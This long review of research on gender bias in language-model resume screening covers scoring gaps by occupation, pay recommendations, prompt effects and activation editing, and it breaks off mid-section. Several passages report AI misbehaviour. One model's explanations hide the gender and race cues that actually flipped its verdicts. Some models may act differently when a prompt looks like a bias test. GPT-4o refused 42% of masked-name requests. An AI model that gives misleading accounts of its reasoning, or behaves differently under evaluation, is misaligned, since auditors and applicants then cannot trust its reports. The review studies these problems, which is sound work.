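Even when models have resumes to read, they can favor one gender when scoring and the other when ranking. *FAIRE* (Wen, Patil and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on real resumes from ten fields. The models first scored each resume separately from 1 to 5, then ranked a man's against a woman's. With two candidates, an average rank of 1.25 means coming first 75% of the time. By that measure, GPT-4o-mini put women first in 75% of pairs, Llama 3.3 70B in 62%, Claude 3.5 Haiku in 37% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 11%.

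Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked men first nearly nine times out of ten, even though it scored women slightly higher. Averaged over the ten fields, it gave resumes with women's names 4.27 and those with men's names 4.21.

Position bias may be responsible. Wen and colleagues do not describe reversing the order of the candidates, and Ministral's results show that order alone can produce a share of 1% or 99%. Rozado's study did balance the order, and both Claude 3.5 models favoured women in it. But GPT-4o-mini also tended to choose the first candidate in that study. So if Wen and colleagues always listed the man first, order must have affected Claude far more than GPT-4o-mini.

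The ranking task had other weaknesses. The two resumes in a pair came from different originals, and the researchers do not mention swapping the names between them, so one gender may have had the better resumes. They also merged five job descriptions into one, which made it harder to tell who suited the job. The ranking prompt they print, from the race version, included each candidate's race and had the model list the races from best to worst. If the gender version did the same with gender, it drew far more attention to gender than a name on a resume would.

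Some of the printed results contain errors. GPT-4o's average ranks are 1.15 for women and 1.50 for men, but the ranks of two candidates must add up to 3. GPT-4o probably favoured women, but we can't tell by how much. GPT-4o's scores also match GPT-4o-mini's to two decimal places in all ten fields, for both men's and women's names, which suggests that someone copied one model's results into the other's rows. The Claude models' preference for men is therefore a reason to test them again with the order balanced, but only weak evidence that they penalise women.

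### Search models that rank resumes by similarity

The text-embedding models that Wilson and Caliskan tested produce a ranking rather than a score or a choice. The model turns each resume and each job description into a list of numbers. To compare two texts, a program multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the products, which gives a similarity close to 1 when the texts are closely related. Wilson and Caliskan averaged this similarity over ten wordings of the search instruction and selected the top 10% of resumes for each job. Position bias can't arise because the model processes each resume separately.

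This method is as sensitive to slight preferences as a forced choice. The copies of a resume are identical except for the name, so the name alone decides which copies rank higher. Resumes from the right occupation scored on average only 0.04 higher in similarity to a job description than resumes from the wrong one, so very small shifts in similarity can change which resumes are selected.

Wilson and Caliskan ran 27 tests, one for each combination of three models and nine occupations. The models significantly favoured men's names in 14 tests (51.9%) and women's names in three (11.1%), with no significant difference in the other ten. The three that favoured women were for engineers, sales workers, and marketing and sales managers. Only 15% of the engineers were women, so the models were not simply reproducing the gender make-up of each occupation.

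The penalty for women is less secure than these figures suggest, because it does not appear within either race:

| Comparison | Women's names ahead | Men's names ahead | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All names | 3 | 14 | 10 |
| White names | 7 | 5 | 15 |
| Black names | 18 | 4 | 5 |

Women's names did slightly better than men's among White candidates and much better among Black candidates, yet men's names did better when the researchers combined the two groups. The results need not match exactly, because each comparison selects its own top 10% and the cut-offs differ, but it is hard to see how that could reverse the direction in so many tests. Wilson and Caliskan do not explain the contradiction. They attribute the gender differences largely to a preference for Black women over Black men, which should have put women ahead overall.

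Shortening the resumes to a name and a job title raised the share of tests with a significant gender gap from 63% to 85%. As in the other studies, names mattered more when the model had less information, but here all of the increase came from tests that favoured women.

All three search models descend from the same base model, Mistral 7B v0.1, and all three tests that favoured women came from one of them, GritLM. Its developers trained it to generate text as well as to search, while the other two learned only to represent texts for tasks such as search. Because the models share a base, the difference between GritLM and the others must come from later training, but three tests are too few to show which part of that training mattered. The results from Mistral's chat models are also inconclusive, since Mistral 7B favoured women in Rozado's study and Ministral mostly chose whichever candidate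 came first. Bone and colleagues made a more direct comparison by testing a newer Ministral before and after post-training.

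## Six models across 98 occupations: an average that hides opposite gaps

A model's average gender gap can be zero even if the model penalises women in some jobs and men in others. *Automating inequality?*, a paper published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on 16 November 2026, found this pattern in six models. The average screening gap across 98 American occupations was close to zero, but in occupations where fewer than 10% of workers are women, women were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass the first screen.

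### Writing and screening as separate steps

Some applicants use a language model to write a resume, and some employers use one to read it. The study tested both steps. It grew out of a project at Bocconi University in Italy. Elass (2024) registered the design in May under the title *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*. The plan was to tell each model that the applicant was a woman, to tell it that the applicant was a man, or to say nothing about gender. Elass, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) presented an early version under the same title that December.

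The final study tested OpenAI's GPT 5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, xAI's Grok 4.1, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek 3.2, according to Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*. The researchers had the models write 35,280 resumes, 60 per model for each occupation, and varied only the applicant's gender in the instructions. They then asked the models to score the candidates and suggest a salary.

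The resumes differed by gender before any model scored them. Resumes the models wrote for women more often emphasized friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties, which rarely lead to promotion. The researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, then trained a classifier to guess from the remaining words whether a resume was for a man or a woman. It was right 81% of the time. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) notes that this figure applies to the generated resumes and doesn't show how well an employer could identify the gender of real applicants.

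A gap in scores could therefore come from the text or from the stated gender. An invented example with scores out of 100 shows how to separate the two:

| | Labelled as a man | Labelled as a woman |
|---|---|---|
| **Text written for a man** | 75.0 | 73.8 |
| **Text written for a woman** | 74.2 | 73.0 |

Changing only the label lowers the applicant's score by 1.2 points, and changing only the text lowers it by 0.8. A woman who asks a model to write her resume and then applies to an employer who uses the same model scores 2.0 points lower than a man who does the same. A paired-resume audit holds the text fixed, so it would measure only the 1.2 points. Hiding the applicant's gender from the screener would remove those 1.2 points but leave the other 0.8.

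The models scored the same document differently when the label changed from woman to man, and the wording they had chosen for each gender also affected the scores. The 4.8-point penalty may include both effects, so it is not directly comparable with the callback gaps that Gao and colleagues measured on fixed profiles.

When the researchers supplied details of the candidate's education and experience, the models wrote more similar resumes for men and women, but the bias in scoring remained. Full resumes are therefore not enough to make a screener neutral. Wang and colleagues' test of resume length suggested the same for GPT-3.5.

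### Women lose in some jobs and men in others

Women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where at most 10% of workers are women, and higher by about the same amount in occupations where more than 80% are. These differences roughly cancel in the average.

Human recruiters show a similar pattern. Galos and Coppock's fitted line puts the gap between -3.0 and -2.2 points for occupations with up to 10% women. The models' penalty of 4.8 points is larger, although it comes from a simulation with generated resumes. The models may also resemble past recruiters rather than current ones, since Schaerer and colleagues found that the human penalty for women in male-typed jobs had disappeared after 2009.

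In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, calls the models a mirror of the labour market and says an AI system can look fair on average without being fair in any particular occupation. That is possible, but it probably overstates this result. If the gap rises from negative to positive as the share of women grows, it is likely to be near zero in many mixed occupations.

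Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026), at the University of Guanajuato in Mexico, found further support for the general pattern. They tested language models on more than 14,000 synthetic resumes, and the direction of the gap broadly followed the job's gender stereotype, except for chief financial officers. This exception suggests that the share of women in an occupation doesn't fully predict how a model will treat female candidates. Cruz and colleagues conclude that employers need to test a model's fairness in the specific context where they use it.

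Averages can also hide disparities in screening systems that employers already use. Earlier research that pooled a vendor's data had found little adverse impact. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied 4 million real applications to 156 employers, all assessed by one vendor's algorithms, in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. They examined each position separately and found that about 26% of Black applicants' applications went to positions where the algorithms had an adverse impact on them under the standards of American employment law. Their result concerns race, and the applicants had different qualifications, so it doesn't measure the size of any gender gap, but pooling hid the disparity in the same way.

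### How a 2.7% difference in scores affects who gets through

In the researchers' hiring simulation, a score difference of only 2.7% became a gap of 4.8 points because many candidates score close to the cut-off.

Suppose that scores follow a bell curve with an average of 75 and a standard deviation of 15 within each gender, and that women average 2 points less than men, which is about 2.7%. The effect then depends on how many candidates the employer advances:

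| Share of all candidates advanced | Men advanced | Women advanced | Gap in points | Women's rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.7% | 47.3% | -5.3 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 21.9% | 18.2% | -3.7 | 0.83 |
| 5% | 5.7% | 4.3% | -1.4 | 0.76 |

The first row comes close to the simulated gap, although the average and spread are invented. As the employer becomes more selective, the percentage-point gap shrinks but women's relative chances get worse. At 5%, the ratio falls below the four-fifths threshold, even though the scores are the same in every row. An audit that reports only the percentage-point gap at a generous cut-off can therefore understate the harm to women who apply for competitive jobs.

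### The mix of occupations can change the sign

An audit's overall gap is a weighted average of the gaps in the jobs it includes. With two groups of jobs, it is

G = f × g_F + (1 - f) × g_M

where f is the share of applications for female-dominated jobs, g_F is the gap in those jobs and g_M is the gap in male-dominated jobs. Take an invented model with gaps of +5 and -5 points:

| Jobs in the audit | Calculation | Overall gap |
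|---|---|---|
| Half of each | 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (-5) | 0 |
| 80% female-dominated | 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (-5) | +3 |
| 80% male-dominated | 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (-5) | -3 |

Two careful audits of the same model could thus report opposite results, one a preference for women and the other a penalty, because they tested different jobs. If one audit had used an older version of the model and the other a newer one, a reader might wrongly conclude that the developer had reversed the bias between releases, even though only the jobs had changed.

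Carrasco Farré thinks this cancelling explains why earlier studies contradicted each other, and it probably does explain part of the disagreement. Gaebler and colleagues found that models favoured women for teaching jobs, as expected where most applicants are women. But the mix of jobs explains the conflict over GPT-3.5 less convincingly. Gao and colleagues found a gap of -1.9 points, while An and colleagues' scores implied one of about +2.3. If GPT-3.5 had a gap of +5 points in female-dominated jobs and -5 in the rest, female-dominated jobs would have to make up 31% of the first audit and 73% of the second. Such a large difference seems unlikely, because both audits used entry-level American jobs.

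Several other results show the same slope, but with women ahead throughout. In Rozado's study, women were ahead in all 70 professions, and Wang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured women less in construction than in healthcare. A different mix of jobs would change the size of the average gap in these results but not its direction. The direction can change only if a model penalises women in some of the jobs, as the six models in *Automating inequality?* did on average.

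Using the same jobs for every model removes this problem from comparisons between versions. Gao and colleagues did so with their entry-level postings, so the mix of jobs can't have created the change of sign between GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini. It could still affect what the change means. Suppose that 60% of an audit's jobs are male-dominated, and that a developer reduces the penalty for women in those jobs but changes nothing else:

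| | Male-dominated jobs | Female-dominated jobs | Overall gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older version | -5 | +5 | -1.0 |
| Newer version | -1 | +5 | +1.4 |

The newer version still penalises women in male-dominated jobs and men in female-dominated ones, and the overall gap reverses only because one of these penalties has shrunk. If both had shrunk in the same proportion, the overall gap would have moved towards zero without changing sign. Telling these cases apart requires the gap by occupation for each version, which Gao and colleagues did not report.

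Opposite gaps could also explain the null result for GPT-5.4-mini in Gao and colleagues' audit. The larger GPT 5.4 was one of the six models whose combined results show women behind in some jobs and ahead in others, although those results don't establish that pattern for GPT 5.4 itself.

For the same reason, the study can't show whether the occupational pattern has become stronger or weaker over time. It does show that the pattern extends beyond the chat models of 2023, because the oldest of the six models, Llama 3.3, came out in late 2024.

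### How many resumes an occupation needs

The European Union's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk, and Carrasco Farré argues that auditors should test them one occupation at a time, because an audit based on averages would approve a system that treats applicants unfairly in particular jobs. Testing each occupation takes more data than an overall test. With 60 resumes per model in each occupation, half of them for women, and a pass rate near 50%, the standard error of the gap for one model in one occupation would be about 13 points. A gap of 4.8 points would be too small to detect, which is a good reason to group occupations by their share of women.

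Pairing the resumes greatly reduces the number an auditor needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 4.8-point gap in one occupation, an auditor would need about 1,700 separate resumes for each gender. With pairs that are identical except for the name, about 330 pairs would be enough if the name changed the verdict in one pair out of ten. At 330 pairs per occupation, an audit the size of Gao and colleagues', with 48,048 pairs for each model, could cover more than a hundred occupations.

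An employer needs to test fewer occupations, since it only has to cover the jobs it advertises. A hospital and a construction company could use the same model and see gaps in opposite directions, in which case the average over 98 occupations would not describe the gap at either employer.

### Names, stated gender and assumed age

The study's main experiments stated the applicant's gender outright, which makes it clear but is unlike most real applications. The researchers therefore also ran a version in which only a typically male or female name indicated gender. They looked at the salaries the models recommended in occupations where men earn much more than women. With names, five of the six models still recommended less for women, while GPT 5.4 recommended more.

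A stated gender and a gendered name are thus not interchangeable, even for a single model. This complicates comparisons across generations, because an audit of an older model may have used stated gender while an audit of its successor used names. The safest comparison gives both versions of a model the same signal, and preferably repeats the test with a second signal.

A candidate's gender can also affect the age a model assigns them. In the Stanford-led study *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) had ChatGPT write and evaluate resumes. The resumes it wrote portrayed women as younger and less experienced than men, and it rated older men's applications more highly. American census data show no systematic age difference between working men and women, so ChatGPT was not just reproducing the make-up of the workforce.

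Assumptions about age could make the gender gap differ between junior and senior jobs. A model that treats women as less experienced may do them little harm in an audit of entry-level jobs, which require little experience, but penalise them for jobs that require twenty years. Most of the audits that found a preference for women in GPT and Claude models used entry-level jobs or did not report results by seniority, so their results may not apply to older women seeking senior posts. An auditor could test this by varying the graduation date along with the name, while giving men and women of the same age the same experience.

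### Pay recommendations

Unlike the gaps in scores, the gaps in recommended pay did not cancel out on average. When the researchers stated the applicant's gender, the models recommended 1.6% less for women than for comparable men, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. In occupations where the real pay gap is especially wide, the difference could reach about $186.

These gaps are well below the actual pay gap between American men and women, but they fit Gerszberg and colleagues' finding that models could favour women in hiring decisions and still offer them less money. A null result in screening therefore doesn't show that a model treats men and women equally in the rest of the hiring process. The gaps could also affect job seekers who ask a model what salary to request. A woman who takes the answer as objective may ask for less than a man with the same record, and she can't see the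 figure he would have received.

### Asking for neutrality or for a preference

Carrasco Farré says that in his experience many companies rely on prompt instructions to correct bias. In the study, asking the models to be gender-neutral changed almost nothing. Asking them to favour women raised women's scores far too much, by more than 20% according to SMC España, compared with the 2.7% penalty in the most male-dominated jobs.

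Antipov reports that the models inflated women's scores regardless of occupation. The instruction therefore gave women a large advantage even in jobs where they were already ahead. An accurate correction would have to raise women's scores in some jobs, lower them in others and leave many unchanged.

Post-training could fail in a similar way. If it taught a model to rate women slightly higher in every job, the overall gap could move from a penalty to zero, or from zero to a preference, while the difference between male-dominated and female-dominated jobs stayed just as large. In the invented model with gaps of -5 and +5 points, raising both by 3 points gives -2 and +8. The average across an even mix of jobs rises from 0 to +3, but women are still penalized in the male-dominated half.

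## The same model under different instructions and hiring contexts

Gao and colleagues gave every model the same prompt. That makes their comparison fair, but another prompt might have ranked the models differently. If changing only the prompt shifts one model's gender gap as much as the gap differs between models, a ranking under one prompt is weak evidence about how developers trained the models. The gap did shift that much in at least one model, mostly from almost no gap to a clear preference for women.

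### Asking five models to ignore gender

In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues tested whether models still favour women when the whole prompt is in Japanese, and whether telling them to ignore gender stops this. They took 60 of the real American resumes that Wang and colleagues had used, half from finance and half from healthcare, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite them as *rirekisho*, the standard Japanese resume. Each candidate applied for a higher-status and a lower-status job, such as doctor and nurse. The researchers made 24 versions of each resume, 12 with men's first names and 12 with women's, all with the surname Sato. Five models scored each version from 1 to 10.

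Women's overall score was 0.162 points higher than men's (95% interval 0.121 to 0.203), or 1.8% of the scale's range. Women also scored 0.141 points higher on fit with Japanese workplace culture, although they hold only about 11% of managerial posts in Japan.

The researchers then added an instruction to "completely disregard the candidate's name and gender", not to infer gender from the name, and to judge only the skills, experience and achievements in the work history. The table gives the standardised paired difference, d_z, with and without this instruction.

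| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.383 | +0.287 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.343 | Positive and significant |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.310 | +0.242 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.153 | +0.081 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.072 (not significant) | +0.125 |

With the instruction, all five models significantly favoured women. The average gap was +0.137 points, and the researchers' main statistical model estimates the instruction's effect at -0.023 points (interval -0.068 to +0.021). The instruction may have done nothing or removed up to about two-fifths of the gap. In *Automating inequality?*, a neutrality instruction also changed almost nothing. Hoffstedde and colleagues tried only one wording, so another might work better.

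Llama 3.3 70B's apparent shift from no gap to a preference for women could easily be due to chance. The first estimate comes from only about 600 pairs and has an interval from -0.010 to +0.153. Gao and colleagues' much larger audit found a small but clear preference for women in the same model.

Hoffstedde and colleagues also tested a program that replaces names with a neutral marker. The gap fell by 0.135 points, almost to zero, because removing the names made the man's and the woman's prompts identical. The models still gave different scores to 17% of these identical pairs, even at temperature zero. Such noise lowers d_z without changing the raw gap, so part of the difference between models in the table could come from differences in how consistently they score identical prompts. GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests with a masked name, and the researchers left it out of this analysis.

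Masking names would probably achieve less with real applications, because a real *rirekisho* includes a photograph and hobbies can also suggest gender. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on anonymised resumes set in Singapore and found that the models used hobbies and activities to infer gender. Resumes with cues typical of Chinese or Caucasian men did better than those with cues typical of Malay or Indian women, but these groups differ in ethnicity as well as gender, so the comparison does not isolate a gender gap. Asking the models to explain their decisions did not reliably reduce the bias, and in some models it may have increased it.

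### Adding company details and a limit on interviews

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether models that look even-handed under a simple prompt stay that way under a realistic one. Marks works at Anthropic, which made two of the eight models tested. The simple prompt asked for a yes or no on one of 111 real IT resumes, with names and pronouns signalling the candidate's race and gender. The realistic versions added a company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page. Some also gave the job's location, and some said that more than 200 people had applied, only ten could be interviewed, and the model should accept roughly the top 10%.

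Every prompt, including the simple one, contained one of four instructions against discrimination, so the study has no baseline for measuring the effect of such an instruction. It does test whether a model given one stays even-handed when the context changes. The gaps below are in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions and calculated from the published callback rates.

| Model | Simple prompt | Meta's details | General Motors' details and top-10% limit |
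|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +3.8 | +6.1 | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +1.1 | +4.9 | |
| Gemma 3 12B | +0.9 | +2.6 | +3.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.7 | +2.6 | |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.2 | +2.0 | +1.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | +0.2 | +0.3 | +3.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | -0.3 | +6.8 | +3.5 |

Six of the seven models looked roughly even-handed under the simple prompt. The exception was GPT-4o, although Karvonen and Marks write that the instructions brought bias close to zero in all the models. With Meta's details, every model's average favoured women. Gemma 2's average hardly changed, although Karvonen and Marks write in a caption that all four open models developed a substantial preference for women. It did rise with General Motors' details and the limit on interviews.

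Assuming the name changes one verdict in ten, each average has a margin of error of about 2 points either way. By that rough standard, the increases with Meta's details are clear for Mistral and Claude Sonnet 4 but could be due to chance for the other models.

Mistral's gap changed by 7.1 points with no change to the model. That is more than the difference Gao and colleagues' audit found between GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini (3.8 points) or between the two Claude Haiku models (5.4 points). Mistral also went from the lowest gap of the seven models with the simple prompt to the highest with Meta's details, so an auditor who used only one of these would have ranked it as either the least or the most favourable to women.

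The added text also made the models stricter, which can widen a gap in points by itself. Mistral advanced 87% of candidates under the simple prompt and 40% with Meta's details. Odds ratios, calculated from the average callback rates, allow for this:

| Model | Women's odds ÷ men's, simple prompt | Women's odds ÷ men's, Meta's details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.23 | 1.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.09 | 1.25 |
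| Mistral Small 24B | 0.97 | 1.33 |

GPT-4o's preference for women was about as strong in both settings, and the lower callback rate mainly made it more visible. Mistral and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured women more strongly in the stricter setting, so strictness does not fully explain their gaps.

Asking the models for a sentence or two of reasoning before the verdict seemed to narrow the gap at first. With Meta's details, it brought Gemini's average gap down to +1.0 points and GPT-4o's to +3.8. When the researchers added the top-10% limit, both gaps rose to about +8 points. GPT-4o then advanced 24% of women and 16% of men, so men's rate was about two-thirds of women's, below the four-fifths threshold.

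Claude Sonnet 4's explanations did not reveal its bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 resumes on which the model changed its verdict when the candidate's race or gender changed, and its reasoning never mentioned either. In one case it accepted a resume under the name Tamika Williams and rejected the same resume under the name Todd Baker. Both explanations mentioned long experience, a government or military background and a dated format. Claude concluded that Williams's skills would transfer to the private sector, but that Baker's lack of experience at modern technology companies might rule him out.

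The passages about diversity on Meta's page might have led the models to favour women and Black candidates. Karvonen and Marks removed those passages for GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini, and the preferences remained about as large.

### Wording of the instruction and the advertisement

Some of the four instructions worked better than others. Averaged over the seven models, the gap with Meta's details was +4.7 points with a short reminder that discrimination is illegal and +2.5 points with a long text on fair hiring, which warned that favouring either side replaces one bias with another. But the better wording differed between models. Gemini's gap was +0.4 points with the short reminder and +4.6 with the long text. Each of these figures is based on 222 to 240 pairs and has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, so the differences between instructions are much less certain than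 the averages.

Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning may matter less. Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their scoring instruction in two ways, and the gap between Black and White candidates changed by no more than 0.02 points on a five-point scale. A first comparison, which suggested a change of about 0.3 points, was flawed because the reworded prompts had accidentally paired Black names with weaker resumes. They tested for racial gaps, but if gender gaps respond the same way, the large changes in Karvonen and Marks's study probably came from the added information, not the phrasing.

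The job advertisement is also part of the prompt, and its wording may change the direction of the gap. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, gave six small open models 40 invented advertisements. Half used assertive words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and half used cooperative ones such as "collaborative" and "supportive". The models scored how well each job suited a candidate from 1 to 10. The candidates differed only in their stated gender.

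| Advertisement | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive wording | 6.72 | 6.85 | -0.13 |
| Cooperative wording | 7.53 | 7.11 | +0.42 |

Women's scores were significantly higher with cooperative wording, while the smaller increase for men could be due to chance. These separate tests do not show that the gap changed, because one change can be significant and the other not, even when the two are similar in size.

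The assertive advertisements were for posts such as regional director and the cooperative ones for posts such as patient care coordinator, so the models may have responded to the occupation, as the six models in *Automating inequality?* did. Kitahara and Yamaguchi found much the same increase for women when they hid the job titles, but the descriptions still came from advertisements for different jobs. Writing advertisements for the same job in both styles would separate the effect of wording from that of occupation. The models were also recommending jobs to candidates, which is not quite the same as screening applicants.

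### Removing gender information inside the model

An instruction asks a model not to use gender. Karvonen and Marks also tried to take the information away. As a model reads, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Features such as a candidate's gender often shift these numbers in a consistent direction. Their method, affine concept editing, cancels the shift:

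1. Run the model on short invented scenarios about men and women, and average the activations for each gender at each layer.
2. Subtract one average from the other to find the direction in which they differ. The researchers also divide each number by its usual spread, so that a few very large ones don't dominate, and scale the result to a length of 1.
3. Measure how far each average lies along this direction, and take the midpoint.
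4. While the model reads a resume, move every activation to the midpoint along this direction and leave the rest of it unchanged.

For one direction, the last step is

v′ = v - (v·u - b)u

where v is the activation, u is the direction, v·u is how far the activation lies along it, and b is the midpoint. Suppose that texts about men average 2 along the direction and texts about women average 6, so that b is 4. A token in a woman's resume at 5.5 moves down by 1.5, and a token in a man's at 2.5 moves up by 1.5. Both then sit at 4, and this direction no longer tells them apart. Karvonen and Marks did this for race and gender at every token and layer. Setting the value to zero instead of the midpoint left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

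The method requires access to a model's internal numbers, so it could be used only on the four open models. The table gives the average gender gaps before and after the edit.

| Model | Meta's details: before | After | General Motors and limit: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | +6.8 | +2.4 | +3.5 | +0.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +2.6 | +0.7 | +3.5 | -1.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +2.0 | +1.1 | +1.6 | +0.9 |
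| Gemma 2 27B | +0.3 | -0.5 | +3.3 | 0.0 |

The edit removed about two-thirds of the gap Mistral showed when given Meta's details, and most of the gap in several other cases. The paper's claim that bias always fell below 2.5% holds only for averages over the four instructions. With one instruction, Gemma 3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points after the edit.

The directions worked on real resumes even though they came from invented scenarios, many of which had nothing to do with hiring. For race, the edit also reduced a preference that arose when a historically Black college was the only clue to a candidate's race. Masking names would not remove that preference. Karvonen and Marks did not run a similar test for gender, such as one using women's colleges.

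The edit also lowered scores on a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 to 0.5 points in Mistral and Gemma 2, 1.1 in Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 in Gemma 3 12B. With Meta's details, it also raised Gemma 3 12B's overall callback rate from 54% to 67%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain this increase, because 67% is higher than the rate for either gender or either race before the edit. The edit must also have changed something else that affected how readily the model grants callbacks.

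### Ignoring gender or following a fairness instruction

When told not to discriminate, Mistral Small treated men and women almost equally under the simple prompt, but it favoured women by 6.8 points when the same instructions came with a page about Meta. A model that does not use gender should show no gap in any context. Mistral Small behaved more like a model that has only learned to give even-handed answers when a prompt looks familiar, which may show no gap in a simple audit and a large one elsewhere. The edit reduced the 6.8-point gap, which is evidence that the model's internal information about gender was affecting its verdicts.

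One possible reason for such behaviour is that models respond differently to prompts that resemble bias tests. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) asked six open models to choose pronouns for people with a given physical feature, such as long hair. The models used "they" more often and "he" less when the prompt mentioned gender or looked more like a test question. Gao and Kreiss call this a "testing mode", meaning a consistent change in behaviour, not a separate state inside the model. Their task did not involve hiring, so the result shows only that such a shift is possible.

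It is unclear whether models recognise a resume audit. Vohra and Ravikiran showed five models their own earlier requests and asked what the requests were for. When the models answered in their own words, they described none of the single applications as fairness tests. When they chose from a list that included "a test of fairness", the rate at which they picked it ranged from 10% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 96% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The list probably prompted that answer, since the models also chose it for most prompts that contained no demographic comparison.

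Some of the gaps under simple prompts may be small because few resumes were borderline, since the four open models advanced between 86% and 95% of candidates there. Examining a model's internals might eventually help distinguish this explanation from others. Karvonen and Marks saw signs that models with more race- and gender-related features behind their verdicts under simple prompts became more biased in realistic settings, but they tested too few models to draw a firm conclusion.

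Comparing generations reliably requires testing each version in many contexts. Mistral's three gaps of -0.3, +6.8 and +3.5 average +3.3, but if they were a random sample of contexts, the average would have a standard error of about 2 points. Testing more resumes in the same three contexts would barely reduce that error. Gao and colleagues' margins already reflect differences in company, job title and location, but not a change in the instructions, a longer description of the employer or a limit on interviews. The change of sign between GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini is therefore real for their prompt, but its size could be quite different with another prompt.

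### What an employer can learn from one prompt

Employers can reply that they only need to know how a model behaves under the prompt they use, which they keep fixed and can test beforehand. If Mistral favours women by 6.8 points under a company's prompt, that is the gap the company's applicants face. Chen and colleagues also recommend testing each deployment, because the 18 models they tested behaved so differently.

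This is a good answer for the employer's own decision. It also makes a published ranking less useful to that employer, since a model that did well under a researcher's prompt may do badly under the company's. But a company's prompt is seldom entirely fixed, because the advertisement changes with every vacancy and the number of interviews changes with the number of applicants. An audit should therefore use the company's own advertisements and the share of candidates the company intends to advance. Vohra and Ravikiran add that passing a test in one response format does not certify a model for another, so a company that tests yes-or-no decisions and later asks for rankings needs a new test.

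The test also has to include enough resume pairs. If changing the candidate's name changes one verdict in ten, about 3,800 pairs would give a margin of error of one percentage point. The employer would have to repeat the test whenever the developer replaces the model, even if the model's name stays the same.

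## Ten models before and after fine-tuning

Bone and colleagues tested ten open models before and after post-training to measure its effect on the gender gap. The base models favoured women by 2.0 percentage points on average, and post-training added 1.1 points. None of the ten penalised women on average at either stage.

This is strong evidence against Gao and colleagues' proposal that post-training reversed a preference for men. It is weaker evidence that post-training strengthened the preference for women, because base models often guess, and guessing makes any preference look smaller.

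### The design

The researchers chose one model from each of ten developers. Each model dates from 2025 or later, has a public base version, and is small enough to run on a single data-centre chip. The models have 14 to 35 billion parameters.

The prompts drew on job advertisements and online career profiles supplied by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research organisation. They covered 76 occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree, such as accountants, civil engineers, graphic designers and elementary school teachers. For each occupation, the researchers created ten prompts, each with one vacancy and two applicants. Each applicant's profile listed a name, a job title, a degree, a university, a graduation year and a few skills. The model had to choose which applicant to interview.

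One of the two profiles stayed fixed. The other had eight variants, one for each combination of a Black or White name, a man's or woman's name, and an earlier or later graduation year. The researchers ran each variant 20 times, ten with the profiles in each order, to cancel position bias. That makes 76 × 10 × 8 × 20 = 121,600 calls for each model version.

The models ran at temperature 1, so a name that shifts an applicant's chance of selection by 5 points produces a gap of about that size, even if it would change no choice at temperature 0.

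Bone and colleagues used guided decoding to make the base models answer. A program blocked any token that would not lead to one of the two applicants' names. Invalid answers never exceeded 0.4%. But the method also forced a base model to name an applicant when it would otherwise have written something irrelevant, and that name may have had little to do with the vacancy.

These gaps are on a different scale from Rozado's because he swapped the names of both candidates, while Bone and colleagues changed only one candidate's name. A model that chooses a woman over an equally good man 53% of the time has a gap of 6 points in his design and about 3 points in theirs. The post-trained models' average of +3.1 is equivalent to about +6 in Rozado's study, less than half of the +13.8 he found.

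### The regression

For each model version, the researchers fitted an equation of this form:

p = β_F × Female + β_B × Black + β_O × Older + match + occupation + error

Here p is the share of the 20 trials in which the model chose the applicant. "Female" is 1 for a woman's name and 0 for a man's, so β_F is the gender gap. "Match" stands for three measures of how much better the applicant's job title, degree and skills fit the vacancy than the rival's do. A text-embedding model computed these from the similarity between the texts. Every profile appears equally often with a man's and a woman's name, so β_F is the difference between the two average selection rates, and the other terms hardly affect it.

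To measure the effect of post-training, the researchers combined all 20 model versions and added two terms:

θ × Post + λ_F × (Post × Female)

"Post" is 1 for a post-trained model and 0 for a base model. The gender gap is β_F for a base model and β_F + λ_F for a post-trained model, so λ_F is the change in the gap that came with post-training. The estimates are 2.0 points for β_F (standard error about 0.1) and 1.1 points for λ_F (standard error about 0.2).

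### Results by model

The table gives each model's gender gap in points, rounded except where the paper prints a decimal. The last two columns give the coefficient on the match between the applicant's skills and the vacancy. A coefficient near zero means the model hardly used skills.

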